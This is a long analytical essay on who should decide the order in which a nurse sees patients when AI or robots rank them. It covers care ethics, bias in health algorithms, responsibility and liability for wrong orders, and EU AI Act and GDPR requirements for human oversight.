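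On these views, the nurse owes the woman in bed 7 more than the correct place in a queue. The nurse should notice that the woman is frightened, and perhaps sit with her for a minute after the danger of a fall has passed. A program that counts only prevented falls would treat that minute as wasted.

Stokes and Palmer ask readers to imagine a hospital where robots do all the nursing, more safely and cheaply than people did. They expect most readers to feel that something is missing. They think it is care, which current AI can't give because it isn't a moral agent in a relationship with the patient. They therefore reject Etzioni and Etzioni's earlier proposal to give each task to whoever does it better. Machines might eventually do every task better, and that rule would then leave no place for nurses.

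Their own proposal combines two distinctions. Direct care involves contact with the patient, while indirect care, such as record-keeping, happens away from the patient. Fundamental care meets basic needs such as food, washing, safety, comfort and dignity. By default, a person should be present for care that is both direct and fundamental. For example, a robot may lift the spoon at mealtimes if someone is there to keep the patient company. For other care, a machine may take over if it respects nursing's core values, doesn't displace what only people can meaningfully do, and supports or expands nurses' opportunities to do it.

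Stokes and Palmer don't discuss ranking patients. It would probably count as indirect care, because evaluating patient information does, and also as fundamental care, because it affects safety. They suggest that human oversight may be enough for care that is both. But Tronto's account begins with attentiveness to need, which is hard to separate from choosing whom to attend to. Stokes and Palmer's last condition may be the most useful one for a ward. A list would meet it by saving the nurse ten minutes that she can spend with a frightened patient, but not if it fills those minutes with another visit.

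They allow exceptions when patients prefer a robot or when staff are short. The second exception is awkward because nurses need to rank patients mainly when staff are short. A hospital that is always short-staffed could always use this exception.

Defenders of impartial rules reply that attention to particular people easily becomes favouritism. A nurse may go first to the patient who thanks her, or who reminds her of her father, and sincerely believe that she is responding to need. The best-known example of biased judgement is a committee that chose dialysis patients in Seattle in the 1960s. According to the University of Washington's *Resource Allocation*, the committee first considered likely medical benefit and then, because too many patients remained, "social worth". It ended up favouring people who were popular, had graduated from school or were religious. Many bioethicists thought a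 lottery or a queue would have been fairer. So first come, first served may be better than prejudiced judgement, even though it is much worse than a good measure of need.

The Seattle committee's members openly applied a bad criterion, and they weren't nurses choosing which patient to see next. The differences in undertriage between Black and White patients in California are a closer comparison, though they don't show that nurses deliberately favoured anyone. Together, the two cases are reason enough to check nurses' discretionary decisions for patterns.

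Attending to a particular person is often compatible with fairness. If a nurse goes early to a man with dementia because waiting distresses him, she is using personal knowledge to identify a need. She can check whether she is being fair by asking herself if she would do the same for a patient she disliked. A priority rule can allow reasons like this and exclude gratitude, charm and social standing.

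### What the program predicts

A program can apply the same formula to everyone and still be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. The classic example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined how it worked at one large hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

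Sick people generally cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Because the risk score used cost as a proxy for illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

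The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A hospital that checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong. The error was treating predicted spending as a measure of need. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that also predicted health, the bias fell by 84%.

The study changed what people look for when they audit a medical algorithm. Some of the same researchers later published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which advises organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict and compare it with what the algorithm actually predicts. That comparison is also useful for newer triage programs, such as the aid that Levin and colleagues describe, which separates levels 3, 4 and 5 by the risk of admission to hospital.

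Admission depends on more than illness. A doctor may admit a patient who lives alone and send an equally ill patient home with her daughter. If the program learns that pattern, it may give the first patient a more urgent level. And if doctors have been slower to admit some groups of patients, the program may give those groups less urgent levels than they need. Levin and colleagues' results don't show that either happens, but a hospital could check by seeing whether patients with the same predicted risk turn out to be equally ill.

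On the four-bed ward, a program that predicted nurses' workload would favour patients who take a lot of time, and one that predicted complaints would favour patients whose relatives complain. Both could be very accurate. Before asking how accurate a program is, a hospital should ask whether it would be willing to tell patients which prediction their place in the queue depends on.

### Who should set the rule

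A vendor has some claim to set the rule because it can test it on data from many hospitals and understands how changing one weight affects the rest of the program. A small hospital that set its own rule might do worse. But the vendor doesn't answer to the patients, and it may know little about nursing. In Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that some AI companies have doctors on staff but no nurses.

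The hospital knows its wards, employs the staff and can change the rule when something goes wrong. It also usually owns the robot, which seems to matter to people. In a poll with 325 responses described in Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink*, more than three quarters thought a robot should at least sometimes give in to a patient's unhealthy requests if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. The poll's scenario had only one patient, at home, so it is weak evidence about how to choose between patients.

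A hospital also has to consider its budget. Lozano discusses a program that predicts who will survive intensive care. Patients might accept it if its purpose is to spare people burdensome treatment that won't help them, but they would have good reason to worry if its main purpose were to save money. A ward list raises the same suspicion if it moves patients up because they are nearly ready to leave and their beds will soon be free.

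Nurses know what happens after a program sends an alert or a list. Goettl wants a working triage nurse involved when a hospital redesigns triage, and thinks a nurse who specialises in computer systems can't replace that nurse, because the project needs both kinds of expertise. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, go further and want nurses on the teams that design AI systems. They also want nurses and other health professionals to work with ethicists, informaticians and patients to shape and monitor whatever moral codes those systems use.

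This is a stronger case for including nurses than for letting them decide alone. Nurses can explain better than almost anyone what a fall does to an 85-year-old, but the people who might suffer a fall or a late antibiotic should have a say in how to weigh one against the other. Patients may also not share nurses' moral judgements. *When You Think of and Identify Yourself as a Nurse* reports that identifying as a nurse makes these judgements more deontological (based on duties) and less utilitarian (based on total benefit), though that doesn't make them worse.

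Patients bear the results of these decisions, and Lozano argues that a decision system is legitimate only if the people it affects have a real say in it. Patients can judge more fairly beforehand, when they don't know whether they will be the man with the falling blood pressure or the woman climbing out of bed. Asking them at ten past three would be no use, since each would want to come first. People with dementia may need someone to speak for them, or the rule will reflect the wishes of patients well enough to take part.

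The public has the best claim to decide when a choice affects whole groups, such as whether age should count, and when taxes pay for the hospital. Persad and colleagues describe how an expert committee in the 1940s gave scarce penicillin to American soldiers before civilians without public input. The committee may have been right, but civilians could die as a result of its decision. A public vote also has dangers, because a majority may care little about a small or unpopular group, and few voters know what a night shift is like.

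None of these groups should set the rule alone. The public, through its elected representatives, could forbid criteria such as wealth or social worth. Within those limits, the hospital could set the weights jointly with bedside nurses and patients, who would each have a vote. The vendor could be responsible for disclosing what its program predicts and how each weight changes the order. The hospital, nurses and patients could work through cases like the four beds and say which order they would be willing to defend to the patient who came last. If they still can't agree whether bed 3 or bed 7 should come first, the rule can leave that decision to the nurse on duty.

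## Who answers for a wrong order, and who should therefore decide

A rule that leaves the choice between beds 3 and 7 to the nurse on duty also makes her the obvious person to blame if the choice turns out badly. Whether blaming her is fair depends on what she could see, what she could change and who else shaped the decision.

Suppose the robot on the invented night shift lists the beds in the order 3, 7, 9, 12. The nurse has noticed that the man in bed 12 is grey and quiet, but she is tired and the list is usually sensible, so she follows it. When she reaches him at twenty to four, he has collapsed from internal bleeding. He survives after an operation and two weeks in intensive care.

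### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility is about what made a difference to the outcome. The list made a difference, and so did the nurse's decision to follow it and the hospital's decision to put only one nurse on duty. A machine can be causally responsible in the same way a wet floor can. Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame. Professional responsibility is about whether the nurse met the standards of her profession, and she may have to explain herself to its regulator. Legal responsibility is about whether a court can punish someone or make them pay.

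One of these often applies without the others. If nobody could have noticed the bleeding, the nurse would have contributed to the man's collapse but wouldn't deserve blame. If she had ignored him to look at her phone and he had been fine, she would deserve blame without having caused any harm. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong. A regulator could criticise her for not writing down how he looked, even if the note wouldn't have helped him.

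Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, also distinguish a duty to look after someone from being answerable for harm afterwards. On the account they adopt, people are answerable for harm only if they were free to act otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The night nurse seems to meet both conditions, because she could have walked to bed 12 and the patient's colour was a warning. But she may have been less free than this suggests. Smith and colleagues imagine a clinician who could refuse to use a program, but only with difficulty, because her hospital has bought it on official advice, her insurer expects her to use it and her patient wants her to.

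The company that supplied the program also meets both conditions. It freely chose to sell a ranking program to hospitals, and it could foresee that a program with no information about pallor would sometimes rank a bleeding patient low. Smith and colleagues conclude that developers owe patients a duty of care and should share responsibility with clinicians. At present, a regulator can remove a nurse from her profession's register, but software companies face no equivalent sanction.

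### When nobody had enough control

With some machines, it may be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that we normally hold people responsible for what they control. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and anyone who then uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

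Machines that keep learning while in use break this connection. One of Matthias's examples is also about who comes first. The lifts in an office tower learn from the traffic how to reduce waiting. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually reach a minimum, but this doesn't rule out a very long wait for one person. Nobody could have predicted or prevented this wait, so Matthias thinks nobody can justly be blamed for it. He calls this a responsibility gap.

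A similar gap would arise at bed 12 if the program kept adjusting its weights to match nurses' choices. Over a busy winter, nurses might often leave quiet patients with nearly normal readings until last, and the program would gradually move such patients down the list. The supplier wouldn't have chosen the new weights, the hospital wouldn't have approved them, and the nurse couldn't see them.

But many ranking programs wouldn't create such a gap in responsibility. If a committee fixed the weights at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the committee can answer for them. Even if the program learns, somebody decided to let it learn on a ward. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. He adds that there may be no safer alternative, because simple programs can't handle tasks like planetary exploration or automated diagnosis. But a hospital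 that wants to put four patients in order can switch off the learning, test each new version before use, or let the nurse make her own list. If it does none of these, it is taking a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular ranking.

A patient can also be compensated when nobody can be blamed. Matthias points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance. The man in bed 12 could recover his lost wages this way without proving that a nurse or a programmer did wrong. He might also want an explanation and a promise that the mistake won't happen again, which an insurance payment wouldn't give him.

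### Blaming the nearest person

People may soon find someone to blame for a wrong order. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the person closest to a machine, even if that person had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for the failure, so the technology still looks sound.

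In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver's failure to brake in time was only one of several failures.

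A hospital's incident report could have the same effect. By seven in the morning, it might record that the nurse noticed a patient looked grey but visited him last. The supplier might need months to find out why the program ranked him low, and by then most people on the ward would have decided who was to blame.

The official definition of a fault can also shift blame to the operator. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the automatic controls handed over to the pilots, and they lost control of the plane. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. A supplier could similarly define a ranking program as working correctly whenever the nurse can override it, which would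 make every bad order she followed her mistake.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. The technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except some patients' pain, and investigators had traced the problem to the software before the public heard about it. The night nurse is more exposed to blame because she saw a warning, and the whole ward will know about the collapse by morning, probably before anyone has found the cause.

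The nurse saw that warning, so she isn't just a scapegoat. If she had time to get to the patient in bed 12 sooner, she deserves some of the blame, but the people who sold the program or put only one nurse on duty still deserve theirs. The famous accidents Elish describes show that people can blame an operator too much, but not how often they do.

### The easiest person to sue

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, expect the law to single out clinicians too. A clinician becomes a "liability sink" when she bears the legal liability for a recommendation she had little part in making.

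Suppose the man in bed 12 sues in England. To win against the supplier, he would have to identify a defect in the program and prove that it harmed him, which could require expensive experts if nobody can see how the program reached its ranking. Proving that the nurse was negligent would take less evidence, because a judge can easily understand that she left a grey-faced patient until last. The hospital, which can afford to pay, would normally be liable for her negligence as her employer, under a rule called vicarious liability. He would therefore probably choose the claim that makes the nurse the person at fault.

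The nurse can suffer even if she pays no damages. Smith and colleagues point out that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in incidents that harm patients can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and that some have killed themselves. Many learn from what went wrong, which helps them cope. But if nobody can explain why the program ranked the patients as it did, the nurse may learn only that she shouldn't trust it.

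Lawton and colleagues' warning is a reasonable prediction based on the rules of English law rather than on court cases about AI. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares an interest as a potential liability sink. Similarly, according to *Accidental injustice* (2024), clinicians alone would probably be found negligent for harm from software defects.

Both articles discuss risk pooling as a remedy. Lawton and colleagues describe an insurance scheme, shared by clinicians and developers, that would cover harm involving AI, with contributions based on risk. Basing contributions on risk is important because a supplier that paid the same amount however badly its program performed would have less reason to improve it.

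### If nurses answer, should nurses decide?

Some of the intensive-care nurses in Istanbul thought nurses should make the decisions because they would be held responsible for the results. One told Sengul and colleagues that people shouldn't leave decisions with legal consequences to AI, because AI would bear no responsibility for them. Another said that if he followed a recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm, the fault would be his. "We cannot blame AI," he said. Their view can be written as a formal argument, as follows.

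1. Whoever answers for a decision should control it.
2. Nurses answer for the order in which they see patients.
3. Machines can't answer for anything.
4. Therefore, nurses should decide the order.

The link between answering for an order and controlling it is convincing for blame, because it is unfair to blame a nurse for an order she couldn't change. But a hospital can remove the unfairness by giving her control or by not blaming her, and the argument considers only the first option. The link is weaker for compensation. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's negligence on a night when no manager was in the building, but few people would conclude that a manager should approve each of her visits.

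Nurses answer for the order of care in the sense that people blame them for it, but it doesn't follow that they ought to answer for all of it. The man in bed 12 waited partly because four patients needed the same nurse, and she didn't write the roster. If being blamed were enough to justify having control, nurses should also control staffing, the budget and the supplier's programming, because people blame them for the results of those too. It makes more sense to decide first what each person should answer for, and then what control they need.

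The claim that machines can't answer for a wrong order is the hardest to dispute. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) explains that a self-learning robot may find unexpected ways to reach a target but can't responsibly choose its own goals, so only people can bear moral responsibility. A robot also can't regret a mistake, and it has no money to compensate patients harmed by it.

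However, this doesn't settle whether the nurse or the hospital should decide. A hospital can apologise through its managers, pay damages and withdraw the program. If it made the robot's list compulsory and accepted responsibility for every order, someone would answer for bed 12. Lifts already determine which floor waits, and nobody demands that a person approve each stop. The argument therefore allows a hospital to use a machine to decide, provided that someone answers for the machine.

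A better reason to prefer the nurse is that she can see how patients are doing when the decision is made. She can examine the man in bed 12 at ten past three in the morning, while the hospital's managers can only answer for the rule and the program they bought. Like the case for nurses' autonomy, this reason holds only as long as the nurse's changes improve the order. If they don't, the hospital should take over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

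Nurses probably decide more carefully when they have to answer for the result, but so do companies. Smith and colleagues argue that a developer shielded by clinicians has no incentive to make its system work better than profit requires. If the nurse gets the whole decision and therefore the whole blame, the people who could fix the program have less reason to do so.

### What professional and ethics bodies say

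Nursing organisations mostly agree that nurses should decide. The Australian College of Nursing's *Position statement artificial intelligence* (2024) calls for strong governance of AI. According to Comms Room's *AI’s role in nursing*, the college's first principle is that nurses must always remain the decision makers.

The American Nurses Association's statement *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) covers robots and is still on the association's list of current statements, *ANA Official Position Statements*. ONS Voice quotes the statement's position that AI which appears to diminish nursing's core values and obligations "must be avoided" unless nurses can use it in a way that protects those values and obligations. A compulsory list that kept a nurse away from a patient she was worried about would probably fail that test, but an advisory list could pass it.

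In April 2026, the American Nurses Association brought together a group of nursing leaders who named unclear accountability and liability as a significant risk when AI tools influence care, so the question of who answers for a wrong order was apparently still open four years after the ethics statement. The American Academy of Nursing (AAN) also lists liability as an issue that needs attention. It calls for human oversight, partly because AI has no emotional involvement in its decisions, but oversight could mean anything from making each decision to reviewing the list once a month.

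The 2012 edition of the International Council of Nurses' code of ethics, which the German Ethics Council quotes, makes nurses responsible for promoting health, preventing illness, restoring health and alleviating suffering. On the night shift, the nurse has these responsibilities towards all four patients, so they don't determine whom she should see first.

A principle that nurses must always decide can also backfire. A hospital could adopt it, leave one nurse with a list she has no time to check, and then blame her for every mistake in it.

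The German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament, spreads responsibility more widely, among caregivers, patients, care facilities, developers, politicians and the bodies that run the health system. The council says it should always be clear who is responsible for the proper use of a robot. Facilities should maintain, check and update their robots, and keep confirming that patients' care still calls for them. If a robot causes harm despite these precautions, the council wants reliable compensation, for instance through liability that doesn't depend on fault and that companies can't disclaim.

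The council was writing mainly about older people and people with lasting disabilities, and some of its advice is hard to apply to ranking patients. It recommends that the caregiver and the patient decide together whether to use a robot, with the patient having the final say. A patient can refuse to let a robot lift her, but a ranking also affects other patients, and she can't agree to it on their behalf.

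### Five ways to share the decision

Three situations help compare the possible arrangements. The first is the wrong list that puts bed 12 last. The second is an unlucky override, in which the nurse goes to bed 12 before bed 3 for good reasons, but the man in bed 12 is only tired and the man in bed 3 gets much worse while she is away. The third is a surge, in which six more patients arrive from a crowded emergency department within half an hour, leaving the same nurse with ten.

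If the machine advises and the nurse decides, she can correct a wrong list by going to bed 12 first. Her position is harder if she does this and the patient in bed 3 unexpectedly gets worse, because the program has left a timestamped record of its recommendation to visit bed 3 first. Doctors in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about legal risks when their own assessment didn't match the AI's recommendation. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians feared being sued for not acting on a risk score, or for acting too slowly. A nurse with the same fear may follow the list to protect herself, even when she thinks it is wrong. The hospital could reassure her by promising in writing to defend any override for which she had a reasonable basis.

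During a surge, the list may change faster than she can check it, and she may have to ignore the advice altogether.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that a program could show the likely results of each choice instead of recommending one. For bed 3, it might show the risk of a move to intensive care if nobody came for ten minutes. They think clinicians could then weigh the program's information as they weigh colleagues' opinions, and would be more comfortable accepting liability. Smith and colleagues are less optimistic, because a probability that a clinician can't check may influence her just as much as a recommendation. Morey and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, since misleading predictions made participants worse at judging patients even though the program recommended nothing.

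If the machine's order stands unless someone overrides it, a wrong order can take effect without anyone agreeing to it. If the nurse is too busy to respond in time, the patient in bed 12 stays last. The hospital set this default and the nurse made no decision, so the hospital should answer for every order that nobody had time to review. An override that turned out badly by chance would probably also look worse under this default, because the nurse would have stopped an order already in force.

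In a surge, this arrangement at least keeps the work moving. But the program may lack readings for the new patients and hand the whole list back to the nurse. Lawton and colleagues mention many Tesla collisions in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to take over safely. A nurse who has followed a list all night would need much longer than that to put ten patients in order.

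If the robot schedules only its own non-clinical tasks, within limits that staff set, it doesn't rank patients and so can't put bed 12 last. The nurse still answers for an override that turns out badly, but no one can cite a machine recommendation against her. In a surge, the robot can still bring blankets, but it can't help her choose which patient to see.

It is hard to decide which tasks count as non-clinical. A robot that brings everyone water might bring it to a patient who mustn't drink before an operation. Delivering monitors and medicines shouldn't count as non-clinical, because a late delivery can change the order in which the nurse sees patients. The German Ethics Council wants care guidelines to specify which activities technology may take over, completely or partly, and which should be free of robots.

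A resource nurse or control room that decides for the whole unit can send a second person, which a ranking of one nurse's patients can't do. If the list puts bed 12 last, the resource nurse can go to that patient herself. Before the unlucky override, the night nurse can tell the resource nurse that she is going to bed 12 and ask for someone to watch bed 3. One clinician in the study of suicide risk models thought she would carry less liability if she saw the scores with a care team instead of alone. However, each member of a team may assume that someone else is responding. Another clinician worried about being off sick while a patient's risk score went unanswered.

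This arrangement is probably best for a surge, because the resource nurse can call in staff and move patients to other nurses. But if every nurse has to wait for her decision, she can become a bottleneck.

Another weakness of a remote control room is that its instruments may not show staff what they need to know, as in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Elish describes how the operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and had to infer it from a different tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. News reports largely blamed human error. Staff watching the patient in bed 12 from a control room would see his nearly normal readings but perhaps not his colour. They could overrule the bedside nurse in good faith and then be blamed for missing something their screens didn't show.

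If the machine decides alone, the nurse's phone shows her one bed at a time, and she can't change the order. She shouldn't be held responsible for where it ranks the patient in bed 12, although she should still raise the alarm if she passes him and he looks ill. She has no official way to override the machine. If she visits him out of turn anyway and the man in bed 3 gets worse, people will probably blame her, so she may obey the machine even when she has good reasons not to.

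A machine that decides alone would be the fastest in a surge. If trials showed that it also ranked patients well there, that would be a serious argument for letting it decide. But surges are unusual, so a program that learns from past shifts has relatively few examples of them. Matthias thinks human supervision is impossible when a machine has to manage too much too quickly, as with sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Ten patients are a lot for one nurse, but she can still put them in some order.

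*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review rather than a legal authority, proposes that the developer should be liable when a hospital correctly uses an autonomous tool. It would hold clinicians liable when the tool is assistive, because they can assess the patient independently. This gives suppliers a reason to call their products assistive. Lawton and colleagues add that a product sold as clinical support is cheaper and quicker to bring to market. But a nurse may have no time to assess patients independently, even if the supplier calls the product assistive.

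The table shows how hospitals, developers and staff could fairly divide moral responsibility under each arrangement. A court might divide legal responsibility differently.

| Arrangement | Developer answers for | Hospital answers for | Staff answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine advises, nurse decides | False claims and undisclosed weaknesses | Choosing the program and leaving time to check it | The nurse's choice, given what she knew |
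| Order stands unless overridden | The same, plus a workable way to object | The same, plus every order nobody had time to review | Overrides, and errors the nurse had time to notice |
| Robot orders its own non-clinical tasks | A robot that exceeds its limits | Approving the limits and maintaining the robot | The limits they set and the jobs they give it |
| Resource nurse or control room decides | Missing or misleading information on the screen | Staffing and communication | The coordinator's decisions and the nurse's reports |
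| Machine decides alone | Faulty rankings | The whole order, and the choice to allow no override | Raising the alarm |

A hospital can combine these arrangements. On an ordinary night, the nurse could decide with advice from the program, while the robot chooses the order of its own non-clinical errands. The resource nurse could take over when, say, one nurse has more than six patients, and record the time. If a patient collapsed later that night, investigators would at least know who was deciding the order.

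## What laws, regulators and contracts require

Some laws reserve particular decisions for a person, which limits the arrangements a hospital can choose. In the United States, hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, must have a registered nurse assign each patient's nursing care. A robot on a labour ward can suggest which nurse should care for which patient, but the resource nurse has to make the assignment. The rule doesn't cover the order in which each nurse then sees her patients.

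The European Union's AI Act mostly lets hospitals choose who decides which patient a nurse sees first, but it requires that someone be able to overrule a high-risk system. That requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Emergency triage under the AI Act

An AI system can count as high-risk under the 2024 Act if Annex III lists its intended use. It can also count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices.

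Annex III lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems. The European Commission's draft examples include programs that prioritise emergency department patients without making a clinical assessment, and chatbots that sort people in a mental health crisis by urgency. They also include programs that local authorities use to allocate limited hours of home care, which the Commission treats as access to an essential public service.

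The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify systems by their intended purpose and treat human oversight as one of the duties that come with the high-risk class. An emergency triage system would therefore be high-risk whether nurses could overrule its list or had to follow it. A supplier couldn't avoid this classification by selling the risk score and the sorting program separately, because the Commission would treat parts that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

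The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Profiling in EU law includes the automated use of personal data to predict someone's health, so a program that ranks patients by risk is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption. But the guidelines are still a draft for consultation, and courts may read the Act differently.

The invented robot's list is harder to classify because it ranks four patients already on a ward rather than emergency arrivals. But if the program predicts deterioration from vital signs, it is probably a medical device that needs an outside check, which would make it high-risk under Annex I.

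### Rosters and delivery robots

Ward scheduling can be high-risk because of its effect on staff. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the employment category covers programs that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour, traits or characteristics. The Commission presumes that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk, according to *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

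A program that gives the most demanding patients to the nurse who never complains would fit the category well, but one that assigns the next patient to whichever nurse is free might not. Either program could leave the patients in beds 3 and 12 waiting for the same nurse, but that wouldn't determine whether it fits, because this part of the Act is about how employers manage workers.

A delivery robot is machinery, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules for AI that is a safety component or is itself the machine. The program that stops the robot from running into people is a safety component.

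The program that chooses the robot's next errand is a less certain case. The Omnibus excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency, but a component also counts if its failure endangers someone's health. If the robot delivers sheets first and the antibiotic for bed 9 arrives dangerously late, the patient's lawyer could argue that the errand program is such a component. The supplier would reply that the program worked as designed and that the hospital failed to mark the antibiotic as urgent.

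The table shows how the rules would probably apply, with the dates that the European Union gives in the Omnibus.

| System | Route into the rules | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sorts emergency arrivals | Annex III, emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Program that predicts deterioration on a ward | Annex I, medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Roster based on nurses' behaviour or traits | Annex III, employment | 2 December 2027 |
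| Delivery robot's collision avoidance | Machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Delivery robot's order of errands | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A triage program that also makes a clinical assessment may fit both of the first two rows, so its supplier would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

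If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. (The 2024 Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply in any case.) A hospital could therefore buy a triage program in 2029 that had never met the oversight rules.

### Who has to be able to say no

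The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the oversight rule as it stood in July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so their extent is open to dispute, but a compulsory list of emergency patients that nobody could change would almost certainly break the rule.

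According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must assign oversight of the AI system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work. If it is an Annex III system that helps make decisions about patients, the hospital must tell the patients too.

Neither article requires the overseer to be the nurse at the bedside. A hospital could give the job to a resource nurse or to a manager in another city. Neither article mentions giving the overseer time to do the job, although a court might decide that "support" includes enough time. If the only person with authority to change the order is asleep or in a meeting, the hospital could formally comply while a patient waits.

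Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. This offers limited protection, since wrong suggestions misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

Suppliers and hospitals must already take measures to help their staff understand AI, whether or not a system is high-risk. Since the Omnibus softened this duty in July 2026, they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The Omnibus also now lets hospitals process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, under strict conditions to look for bias in an AI system. A European hospital could use such data to check a triage program for differences in undertriage like those Sax and colleagues found in California, but this provision doesn't require it to.

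### When a score is itself a decision

Hospitals in the EU faced limits on automated ranking before the AI Act, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents or where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

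Article 22 may apply even if a nurse makes the final choice. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that it can't apply to a credit score if a lender makes the final decision on the loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but the company described its method only in general terms and kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

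The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost everyone with a poor score. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

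Suppose a triage program recommends level 4 for a patient, and the nurse accepts its recommendations almost every time. The program produces the level automatically from personal data, as SCHUFA produced its scores. A long wait could significantly affect the patient if he were bleeding internally, though a ten-minute wait for a jug of water wouldn't. Whether Article 22 applies would then depend mainly on whether the nurse draws strongly on the recommended level.

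Acceptance rates alone can't show whether nurses rely on the program. In the worked example based on the labour-ward simulation, nurses accepted 847 of 1,000 recommendations, but they may have reached many of the same conclusions without it. A hospital could get better evidence by having nurses record their own triage level before seeing the program's, then counting how often they change it. If they nearly always switch to the program's level when the two differ, an override button probably won't keep the score outside Article 22.

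A court might also treat a hospital differently from SCHUFA, which sold its score to a separate lender. A hospital usually runs the program and employs the nurse, so the patient has one organisation to question. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A court could apply that standard to the nurse without using the SCHUFA judgment. A nurse would probably meet it by examining each patient before accepting a level, but not by tapping "yes" to forty patients in ten minutes.

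If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, a solely automated triage decision based on health data needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent, and the GDPR's usual permission to process health data for medical care isn't enough. A hospital without a suitable law would therefore need a nurse to actually judge each case. The European Commission proposed a revision of Article 22 in November 2025, so the wording may change.

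An early warning score that a nurse adds up on paper falls outside Article 22 because no machine produces it. The same score could be covered if a computer calculated it and automatically determined which patients waited.

### Finland's plan

In January 2026, Finnish Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government was planning to allow AI-based systems to assess whether patients need care, which could make Finland a test of how far a national law can go. Kansan Uutiset, a left-wing newspaper, describes the plan as part of wider legislative work on automation and AI in the early stages of care.

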